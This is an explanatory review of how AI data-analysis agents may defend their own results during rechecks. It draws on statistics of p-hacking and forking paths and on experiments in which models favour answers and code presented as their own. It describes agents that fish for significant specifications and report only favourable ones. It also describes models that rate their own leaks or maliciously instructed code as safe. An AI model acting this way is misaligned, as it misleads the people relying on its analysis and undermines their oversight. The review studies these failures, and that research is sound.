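# Motivated reanalysis by AI agents: do they recheck a result or defend it?

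## What it means for an agent to defend a conclusion by reanalysis

AI agents now do a good deal of ordinary data analysis. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it writes code or a database query, runs it, reads the result and decides what to run next. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) uses a fairly typical set-up, in which the model gets a live Python session, a command line and a file editor, and has to finish within 250 messages or an hour. People often ask such an agent to recheck a result, sometimes one that the same agent produced a few minutes earlier. A reanalysis, or recheck, is a second analysis of a question, done to test the existing answer. In a motivated reanalysis, the agent's choices depend on whether they favour a particular answer. This can look just like a careful recheck, because most datasets allow many defensible analyses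 that don't all agree.

In an invented example, a supermarket chain cuts the price of coffee by 10% in 40 of its shops for eight weeks. An agent compares those shops with all the others and reports that the discount raised sales by 4%. A manager asks it to double-check. The agent reruns the comparison, allowing for each shop's usual level of sales, and finds a rise of 0.5%, which is not statistically significant. It then notices that two of the eight weeks contained public holidays, and drops them. The rise is now 2%, still not significant. Next it limits the comparison group to shops in the same region and gets 3.8%, which is significant. It tells the manager that a more careful analysis has confirmed the result.

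A statistician could defend each of those steps. Holidays do distort sales, and nearby shops may well be a better comparison. The problem is that the agent kept looking until it found an effect, then stopped.

### The vocabulary

A specification is one complete set of analytic choices about variables, exclusions, controls, model and test. The agent in the example fitted three specifications during its recheck and reported one. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. This interpretation is sound only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

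In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the choices that the data and question leave open to the analyst "researcher degrees of freedom". These choices are often routine, such as deciding which reaction times are too fast to count. In about 30 psychology articles, they found rules that included excluding the fastest 2.5% of responses, anything under 100 milliseconds, or anything under 300. None of these rules is wrong, so an analyst can justify any of them.

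To show how much this freedom allows, Simmons and colleagues tested a hypothesis that cannot be true. Students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard an instrumental track (p = 0.04). The participants were real and the statistical test was standard. But the short write-up left out a third song, ten other questionnaire questions, and that the experimenters had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The reported analysis also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

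P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, then reporting that one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that many researchers they knew, themselves included, admitted to dropping variables, conditions or participants to reach significance. Nobody thought of it as fraud. In 2011 they had argued that p-hacking requires only ambiguity about the right choice and a desire for a significant result. Agents face the same ambiguity, because it comes from the data and the question. Whether anything in an agent works like that desire is an empirical matter.

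An analyst can also get into trouble without trying more than one analysis, and this point is easier to miss. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write $y$ for the data, $\phi$ for the specification and $T(y;\phi)$ for the resulting test, and set out four procedures:

- There is a single possible test, $T(y)$.
- Many tests are possible, and the analyst fixes $\phi$ before seeing the data. Preregistration does this in a dated record that holds the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule.
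- The analyst runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data: $T(y;\phi(y))$.
- The analyst runs $J$ tests and reports the best of them: $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$. This is "fishing".

Forking paths are the analyses that the analyst would have run had the data looked different. Gelman and Loken think most researchers run one analysis whose details depend on the data, $T(y;\phi(y))$, hear criticism of this as an accusation of fishing, and reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. That reply does not answer the criticism, because a p-value depends on what the analyst would have done with many other hypothetical datasets.

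In the coffee example the agent fished, and its log would show it. Suppose instead that it had first plotted weekly sales, seen a slump in the holiday weeks, dropped them and fitted one model. The log would then show only one model and no sign of fishing. Yet if the holiday weeks had shown a boom, the agent might have kept them. So a complete record of an agent's code can rule out fishing but not forking paths, where different data would have led to different analysis choices. With a human analyst, the claim about what they would have done stays hypothetical, and Gelman and Loken admit that it can seem unfair to criticise people for it. With an agent, one can test the claim by running it again on altered data, such as null data, which is built or shuffled so that the effect is absent.

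### Search, selection and verdict

Bias can enter a reanalysis at three stages. In the search stage, the agent chooses which specifications to fit. In the selection stage, it chooses which of them to report. In the verdict stage, it draws a conclusion from what it reports.

The coffee agent went wrong in its search, its selection and its verdict. It kept searching after two null results and stopped at the first significant one. It left the 0.5% and 2% estimates out of its message. It then wrote "confirmed", when a fair reading of the three fits was that the answer depends on the comparison group. These failures can also occur separately. If the agent had listed all three estimates and still written "confirmed", its search would have been lopsided and its verdict wrong, but the manager could have noticed the problem from the message.

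Researchers who study agents draw similar distinctions under other names. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, separate exploration from selection in their agents' logs. They observed that an agent's search can change direction when it reads a result, before it has chosen anything. Two agents given opposite beliefs beforehand got practically the same small negative estimate. One took it as the finding, while the other took it as a sign of confounding and went on to a different model. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, distinguish a "design layer" of methodological choices from a "verdict layer", where a decision rule turns estimates into a claim. They have good reason to keep the verdict separate, because in a large study of human teams, discussed below, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis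 explained only about a third of the variation (strictly, the deviance) in what teams concluded.

The distinction affects which checks will catch the problem. A reviewer who finds the reported specification sound still doesn't know what other specifications the agent tried. Comparing only the estimates across many runs will miss an agent that estimates honestly but then misstates what the result shows.

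### What "motivated" means, and where the pull comes from

Here, "motivated" describes an agent's behaviour and implies no feelings or intent. The decision to drop the two holiday weeks was motivated if the agent would have kept them if removing them had lowered the estimate. Otherwise, it was an ordinary analytic choice, good or bad. The agent's stated reason doesn't settle the question, since there are good reasons both to drop holiday weeks and to keep them.

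At least three things could bias a recheck toward a particular answer, and in the coffee example all three favour the answer that sales rose. The first is the agent's own earlier conclusion, which it has already given to the manager. The second is what the person asking wants or believes. That person may have approved the discount and may have let that show. The third is what the agent already knows about the expected result. Its training text contains many examples of price cuts that raised sales, and an estimate of zero may look like a mistake for that reason alone. Agents can even use such knowledge in place of analysis. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues saw some agents recite published findings from memory instead of analysing the dataset they had.

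A single transcript isn't enough to tell these sources apart, and they need different remedies. If the influence comes from the earlier conclusion, a fresh agent that hasn't seen it should do better. A fresh agent won't help if the influence comes from the manager's wording, which it will also read, or from training, which it shares if it is a copy of the same model. So an experimenter has to vary one source while holding the others constant, for example by presenting the agent's own result as a colleague's or by inventing a product that nobody has expectations about.

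Relying on prior knowledge can be reasonable. An analyst who gets an absurd number should suspect a bug in the code before accepting the number. Prior knowledge becomes a problem when it determines the result of a recheck that is supposed to count as new evidence.

### Error, debugging and chance

Much of what looks like motivated reanalysis has another explanation, the simplest being honest error. An agent might, for example, misread a column. If such mistakes are unrelated to which answer they produce, then over many analyses they make the results more variable without biasing them toward a particular conclusion.

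Legitimate debugging is harder to distinguish from motivated reanalysis, because it also begins with an unwelcome result and ends with a different one. If the tills in some shops had counted every sale twice in two of the weeks, the agent would be right to remove those weeks, however that changed the estimate. A correction like this rests on a fact that someone can check without knowing the result. It also applies to the first analysis, so the agent should rerun that analysis with the same fix.

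Even so, a series of correct fixes can add up to a bias if the analyst looks for bugs only when the result is disappointing. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on people applying for research posts at the World Bank. After seeing six published studies with positive effects, candidates analysed data from a made-up school experiment in which the value 99 stood for a missing test score. The true effect was about zero, but candidates who forgot to remove the 99s were randomly assigned data in which their first regression showed either a clear benefit (about 0.15 standard deviations) or a clear harm (about 0.16). Most missed the error in both cases. Among those who could run a regression, 7.8% caught it when the wrong result was the expected benefit, and about 1.4 percentage points more caught it when the result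 was a surprising harm, a relative increase the paper reports as "almost 20%".

That evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The p-value is about 0.05, and the only comparison Ferman and Finamor preregistered gave an estimate of 1.0 point with a p-value of 0.61. The more precise estimate comes from a second comparison, which they disclose adding afterwards. Lopsided debugging seems very plausible as a mechanism, and this experiment gives it some support but doesn't settle the question.

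An agent's rechecks can also differ by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent with the same instructions will not do the same analysis twice. Alizadeh and colleagues gave two coding agents an identical task 20 times each. Anthropic's Claude Code produced between 14 and 107 estimates per run, and OpenAI's Codex produced between 2 and 58. If one recheck finds "no effect" and the next finds "confirmed", chance alone may explain the difference. Showing motivated reanalysis requires many runs with a pull toward a favoured answer and many without it, and results that shift toward that answer when the pull is present.

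### The same problem among human analysts

The evidence that honest analysts disagree comes mostly from many-analyst studies, in which independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. In the best known, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and the 29 analyses used 21 different sets of control variables. None of the factors examined, which were the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and peer ratings of their analyses, readily explained the spread. A wide range of results therefore doesn't prove that any analyst favored a particular answer.

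*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study on a more political question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates from its 73 teams, with 161 researchers, ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Engzell (2023) argues in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one, because they had two measures of immigration and six policy areas to work with, from pensions to housing. Some of the range may therefore not reflect disagreement.

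The original study concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed 71 of the teams, whose members had stated their views on immigration policy before they began, and came to the opposite conclusion. The earlier regression had controlled for each team's modelling choices. They argue that if ideology affects results through those choices, controlling for them removes that effect. Without those controls, pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams, and combinations of just five design decisions, such as whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

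The gap is disputed. The raw averages barely differ (0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.019 for anti-immigration ones). The difference grows to 0.085 after adjustment, mainly for the teams' academic disciplines, and only nine teams counted as anti-immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, say that the gap rests on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that it is no longer statistically significant once they correct the error. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that there is nothing to correct.

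Both sides supported their case by running the analysis in many ways. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold of 0.10. The critics found no significant effect in 81 of their 84 models, according to the passage quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. The dispute is a clear example of researcher degrees of freedom, but it leaves the ideological gap among humans unsettled. This matters for agents too, because Miao and colleagues assume the gap is real and compare their own results with it.

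Even if the gap is real, the human data cannot show how it arose. The researchers were not randomly assigned their views, and, as Borjas and Breznau point out, nobody recorded which specifications the teams tried and discarded. An experimenter studying an AI agent can randomly assign it a view and record which specifications it tries and discards.

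## What a confirming recheck is worth as evidence

The manager in the coffee example got a confirmation on the agent's third attempt. How much that confirmation should count depends on how likely the agent was to produce one even if the discount had no effect.

When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level finds nothing 95% of the time. If an agent runs $k$ independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is $0.95^k$, so the chance of at least one false positive is

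$$1-(1-0.05)^k.$$

If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 14% for three independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. An agent that runs up to that many tests, stops at the first significant result and reports only that one has the same false positive rate, whatever p-value it reports.

The formula assumes the tests are independent, as if each one used a new sample. Specifications fitted to the same dataset share most of their observations, so they tend to be wrong together. If the 40 discount shops happened to have a good spring, nearly every sensible comparison will show it. If ten specifications always give the same result, they amount to one test, and the rate stays at 5%.

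*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated 12 kinds of p-hacking on data with no effect and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (Ulrich and Miller, 2020) calculated a similar figure for mildly correlated outcomes.

| Search on data with no effect | Tests | False positives | If the tests were independent | Source |
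|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten uncorrelated outcomes | 10 | about 40% | 40% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Ten outcomes correlated at 0.2, tested in one direction | 10 | 34% | 40% | Ulrich and Miller |
| Four ways of handling a continuous predictor | 4 | about 10% | 19% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Seven versions of a two-group test | 7 | about 7.5% | 30% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Twelve methods for removing outliers | at least 36 | almost 30% | at least 84% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |

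Switching between two-group tests rarely changes the answer because the data stay almost the same, while switching to an unrelated outcome brings in new numbers and another chance of a fluke. Larger samples gave little or no protection against flukes in most of these simulations.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured the inflation when language models do the searching. They took records from real databases and randomly assigned an imaginary treatment, so its true effect was zero. Eleven models each had ten rounds on each of 240 such experiments. After every round, the model saw the estimate and p-value and could change which facts about the units' history it adjusted for. The reported 95% interval excluded zero in 11.1% of experiments, far below the 40% expected from ten independent tests. The models' first analyses,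 chosen before they saw any result, excluded zero in 7.5%, so the search added about 3.6 points. This is a fairly mild case, because adjusting for past history in a randomised experiment usually moves the estimate only a little. The coffee agent could change which shops and weeks went into the comparison, which can move the estimate more.

### The recheck in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns these error rates into a measure of evidence:

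$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{confirmed})}{P(\text{no effect}\mid\text{confirmed})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{no effect})}\times\frac{P(\text{confirmed}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{confirmed}\mid\text{no effect})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that, after taking the agent's first report into account, the manager puts the chance that the discount worked at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that a single test detects a real effect 80% of the time (80% power).

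| Recheck | Confirms if the effect is real | Confirms if there is no effect | Likelihood ratio | Probability after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test on fresh data | 80% | 5% | 16 | 87% |
| Best of ten independent looks | almost 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 52% |
| Agent that confirms whatever the data | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% |

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used the same arithmetic for scientific literatures. He also modelled bias by assuming that a share $u$ of the analyses that should have failed are reported as findings. In the manager's case, the 87% falls to 71% if the agent runs one planned test but turns one failure in ten into a confirmation. If it turns three failures in ten into confirmations, the 87% falls to 52%, about the same as for the best of ten looks.

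Selective reporting causes the damage in the second row of the table. If the effect were real and each look had 80% power, about eight of ten independent looks should be significant. Only one was, so if the agent had reported all ten, the manager should have concluded that the discount almost certainly did not work. Because the agent reported only the significant one, the manager saw weak evidence that the discount worked.

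Searching also makes a real effect easier to find, which Ulrich and Miller call power inflation. If a single test has 20% power, one confirming test raises the manager's 30% to 63%, and the best of ten tests raises it to 49%. That gap is much smaller than the one between 87% and 52%. Ulrich and Miller conclude that p-hacking has a modest effect on how often published results replicate, and that the share of true hypotheses among those tested matters much more. But their models stop at eight attempts, which they consider a reasonable upper limit for researchers. Coding agents can make many more, as the runs with up to 107 estimates show.

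They also set aside the case most like a defensive recheck, in which researchers p-hack to replicate their own findings, and suggest calling it "motivated replication". One sign of it is an implausible run of successes. If five experiments each have 36% power, all five will succeed only 0.6% of the time, even when the effect is real.

### What a rerun on the same data can test

The 87% figure holds only for rechecks on fresh data, and most rechecks by agents reuse the old data. A rerun on the old data can still help detect coding errors. If the first script misread a column, a second script written independently will probably give a different answer, so agreement makes a coding error less likely. Agreement is weaker evidence if the same model wrote both scripts, because it may make the same mistake twice. A rerun can also test how much the result depends on analytic choices. One measure of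 this is the m-value, the share of defensible analyses that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

Rerunning the same analysis can't test whether the sample was lucky. An accurate rerun will reproduce the rise in sales whether the discount worked or the discount shops had a good spring for some unrelated reason. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is therefore 1, however many times the agent repeats the analysis. The manager needs data from other shops or other weeks to tell them apart.

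Fresh data help a great deal. Two independent confirmations, each with 80% power, would raise the manager's 30% to 99%. Fresh data can also expose a fluke. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

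Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that without new measurements, further data analysis mostly adds plausible stories. They contrast this with software, where an agent can test each new version of a program and discard what fails. To demonstrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey and told both to make only defensible choices. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms and the other for evidence of no link. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855, respectively.

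This was a toy demonstration, and the results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent estimated that symptom scores on a depression questionnaire fell by 0.045 points for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood serum. The second agent's 95% interval for the same effect ran from a fall of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.06. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the finding of "no evidence of a link" did not contradict it.

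### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

Because of forking paths, a p-value can mislead even when the agent ran only one test. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, state the problem formally. For an analysis $q$ fixed in advance and data $D$ with no effect, a valid p-value satisfies

$$\Pr(p_q(D)\le\alpha)\le\alpha.$$

If the agent chooses its analysis $Q$ after looking at the data, the reader needs a different guarantee:

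$$\Pr(p_q(D)\le\alpha\mid Q=q)\le\alpha.$$

This one covers only the samples that would lead the agent to choose $q$, where the result may be unusually large. In their example, an agent studies how a minimum wage affects employment among teenagers and adults. It focuses on teenagers because their estimated response is larger, then runs one correct test and describes it accurately. Suppose neither group in fact responds, and the two estimates are independent and equally precise. The test on whichever group shows the larger response will then be significant 9.75% of the time, because it is significant whenever either group's test would be.

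Agents sometimes try to fix this by correcting for the number of tests they ran. Gunsilius and colleagues argue that this doesn't work, because the list of tests also depends on the data. The coffee agent would have corrected for three specifications, but it might have run ten if the data had been less favourable. Gunsilius and colleagues instead rerun the agent on parts of the data to estimate a selection multiplier. This is how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when its result looks favourable than it is overall.

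The theory of adaptive data analysis covers the general case, in which each step may depend on the results of earlier ones. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) treats each question as a request for an average. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of their number, so a modest dataset can answer many questions. If the questions can depend on earlier answers, and those answers are exact sample averages, the required sample size can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with only one round of such dependence.

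A year later, the same group gave a simple bound in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). If everything the analyst has learned from the dataset so far fits into $k$ bits, the next step can take at most $2^k$ forms. If each form fails with probability $\beta$ on fresh data, the next step fails with probability at most $2^k\beta$. One yes-or-no answer can therefore double an error rate from 5% to 10%, and after five such answers the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. But this is a worst case, and a real search can do much less harm, as He and colleagues found when they observed 11% after ten rounds.

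Their simulation resembles a recheck. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, then split the records into a training half and a holdout half. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. When tested on the holdout, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. The test was not an independent check because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes. Bertran and colleagues see the same risk in AI agents' work, even when no single step looks unsound.

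One remedy is to limit what the analyst learns. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm that reports only that a result agrees with the training data or, if it does not, gives a figure with noise deliberately added. An agent with direct access to the full dataset has no such limit.

### Keeping a conclusion after a failed check

An agent is sometimes right to keep its conclusion when a recheck fails to confirm it, because the recheck itself may be wrong. The second script could contain a bug, or the new sample could be too small. Even a sound test with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five. By Bayes' rule, a failure on fresh data lowers a 30% probability that the effect is real to about 8%, but lowers a 95% probability only to 80%. An agent with strong earlier evidence should therefore become less confident but still keep its conclusion.

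In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) considers a harder case, in which the agent accepts that its reasoning was probably defective. An agent reads the source code of a software library and correctly infers that attackers can exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without pointing to any error. The code is first-order evidence about whether the function can be exploited, while the warning is higher-order evidence about the quality of the agent's reasoning. If the agent accepts the warning but keeps its belief, it is "epistemically akratic", meaning that it believes something it also judges to be unjustified.

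Agolli argues against Self-Assessment Authority, the rule that an agent should give up any belief it judges unjustified. The first argument is that the rule doesn't follow from a ban on holding a belief while judging it unjustified, because the agent could also comply by dropping the judgement. Philosophers disagree about which of the two the agent should drop, and some think it can keep both.

The rule is easier to defend as a policy. If warnings are usually right and an agent can't tell when they are wrong, it will do better by giving up every challenged conclusion than by keeping every one. Agolli accepts this reasoning but points out that it depends on No Discrimination, the premise that the agent can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than always giving up the conclusion.

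That premise could fail for an AI agent under a condition Agolli calls Dissociation. In Dissociation, the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion uses an internal signal of sound reasoning, but the process that judges whether the conclusion is justified can't access that signal. Some evidence suggests that models contain information they can't report. In an experiment Agolli cites, a classifier reading a model's internal states separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model itself gave 0.74.

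Suppose 1,000 conclusions have each received a warning, and 100 of them rest on sound reasoning while the other 900 do not. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and giving one up scores zero. An agent that gives up every conclusion scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores −800. Now suppose the internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present will keep 95 sound and 45 unsound ones, for a score of +50.

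The agent's self-assessment, which relies on a different cue, rejects 101 of those 140 conclusions. It is correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases overall. But 57 of the 101 rejected conclusions rest on sound reasoning and 44 do not, so withdrawing them all would lower the score from 50 to 37. The cases where the two processes disagree are unusual, so the self-assessment's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

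Agolli proposes an alternative, Comparative Authority, under which a negative self-assessment justifies further scrutiny of a finding but not automatic withdrawal. It should force withdrawal only if there is evidence that letting it do so improves the agent's judgement in the disputed cases. Meanwhile, the agent can mark the finding as contested, seek independent verification or delay an irreversible action.

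The argument shows what is possible, but its example needs a very good signal. When one conclusion in ten is sound, relying on the signal helps only if it is more than nine times as common in sound cases as in unsound ones. Agolli assumes it is 19 times as common. If it were present in 80% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones, an agent that started with 1,000 conclusions would keep 80 sound and 180 unsound conclusions and score −100, so it would do better to give way every time. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that a current system meets the condition. Existing experiments measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

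An agent that overrides a failed check for good reason can look just like a stubborn one. Agolli's second example is an auditing agent that insists a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. Telling such agents apart requires testing, on cases with known answers, whether they keep sound conclusions more often than unsound ones. An agent can't supply that evidence by citing the disputed conclusion, for instance by arguing that a recheck must be wrong because it failed to find the effect.

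## Experiments in which agents face their own earlier answer

It would be fairly simple to test directly whether agents defend their own results. An agent analyses a dataset and reports a conclusion. The experimenter then asks for a recheck, showing the agent its own report in some runs, the same report under a colleague's name in others, and no earlier report in the rest. A log of every specification would show whether the earlier conclusion changed what the agent fitted, reported or concluded. A search of recent preprints turned up no such experiment. The closest studies each test part of it, such as sticking with a quiz answer or revising a statistical report after criticism.

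### Sticking with a first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how merely seeing its own earlier answer affects a language model. The experiment first asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt repeated the question and added advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead. Researchers could not run this comparison on people, because people remember what they answered.

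Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. When the answer was shown and the advice was blank, it never changed. Psychologists call the human version choice-supportive bias, in which people think better of an option because they chose it. Part of the gap is harmless, since a second answer will sometimes change by chance and showing the first answer prevents that. But the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave the two options, also rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when its answer was shown, even though it had no new information about the city.

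The same model gave far too much weight to opposition. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should become

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.63,$$

so it should be less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its average reaction to opposing advice was 2.58 times the correct size. A drop that large would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved it by almost exactly the right amount. Gemma even gave way to advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is worthless on a question with two options. It switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

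When given opposing advice, the model changed its answer in 85% of cases if it could not see its earlier answer, and in 39% if it could.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for the bias. The first was that the model copied the visible answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. Copying therefore can't fully explain the bias, although the model kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The second explanation was that the model gives words in the prompt more weight than facts it has to recall. But the bias was about as large for invented cities whose latitudes all appeared in the prompt.

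The last control is the most relevant to rechecking. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, the bias disappeared. The change rate was 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency rather than from anchoring on any visible answer.

These models are old now. GPT-4o and o1-preview, which showed the same preference for a visible answer, date from 2024. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, by Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, reports a related pattern in tests of 19 models of that generation. One agent chose between two candidates, and an evaluating agent then described traits that were neither good nor bad. Its descriptions were mostly neutral or favourable for the chosen candidate, and negative for the rejected one in every model. Adding the words "to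 you" to a prompt could change the size of the effect a great deal.

### Grading one's own code

In one experiment in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models fixed real bugs in software projects and rated each fix for correctness from 0 to 10. The projects' own tests then showed which fixes worked. The model gave its rating in a fresh conversation with the code in the user's message, in the turn after it wrote the code, or in the same reply as the code.

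In the fresh conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the follow-up and 0.89 in the same reply, mainly because ratings rose more for failing code than for working code.

Khullar and colleagues use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In one setting, presenting code as a model's own made the model five times as likely to approve it, even though the code followed malicious instructions planted in the project. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals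 in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Stating who wrote the answer had very little effect. This seems to conflict with the latitude experiment, in which naming another author removed the bias. The two results could both be explained if the bias depends mostly on where the text appears in the conversation, since a chat transcript marks which words came from the user and which from the model. The model would then treat text in its own turn as its own unless something contradicted that, and a claim of authorship about text in the user's turn would change little. This remains a conjecture because no experiment has varied both position and stated authorship independently in a data analysis.

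The bias was also strongest for code the model had just written itself, and much weaker or absent when the experimenters put someone else's code into the model's turn. A lab that tests a reviewing agent on a fixed set of other people's mistakes will therefore tend to overestimate how well the agent reviews its own work.

### Carrying on down a dead end

An agent that rechecks a result has to decide where to look, while an agent that rates a finished answer does not. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied that decision with ten models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They generated 1,000 fictional worlds, each made up of 19 to 29 short documents. The agents had to search the documents and open the useful ones within a fixed number of steps. No model could answer from memory, because the people and events were invented.

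In one of their questions, Xiao and Yu asked agents which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. A trail of four documents leads to the answer through the curator's delegation, while another trail follows the organising committee and leads nowhere. They gave agents either a fabricated history of ten steps along the wrong trail or a neutral history of the same form and nearly the same length. They then counted how often an agent switched to the useful trail, meaning that at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from that trail.

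Without any history, every model switched every time. With the neutral history, only Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched less often, at 87%. The dead-end history lowered its rate to 23.5%. Compared with the neutral history, the dead-end history reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven other models and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5. Anthropic's Fable 5 was excluded from this part because its safety layer blocks fabricated histories. A record of fruitless work can therefore keep an agent on the wrong path, but for most of these models the effect is modest.

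To test whether ownership mattered, Xiao and Yu rewrote the ten steps as notes and told the agent either that it had done the work itself or that a previous assistant had. No model showed a detectable difference. Qwen3-Next's estimated switching rate was eight points lower after someone else's work, the opposite of what an ownership effect would produce. Because both versions of the notes were in the user's message, the comparison tests only stated authorship, which had little effect on code ratings either. It does not show what happens when the dead end consists of the agent's own turns.

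Xiao and Yu came closer to that in an exploratory variant, where they rigged the results of the first five searches so that agents reached the dead end on their own. Opus 5 nearly always went on to an unrigged search and switched in 85% of those runs, about the same as with the fabricated history. Most other models often stopped before reaching one. Qwen3-Next reached an unrigged search in only 25 of 200 runs, and switched in 24 of those. An agent that stops early has had no chance to switch, so the overall switching rates don't separate persistence from stopping early.

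Models differed much more when given a starting hypothesis. In this test, the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. Three documents supported that answer and three supported the right one.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Runs that found opposing evidence: no hypothesis → wrong hypothesis | Followed the wrong hypothesis after opening that evidence |
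|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | none detected | about the same | 0–1% |

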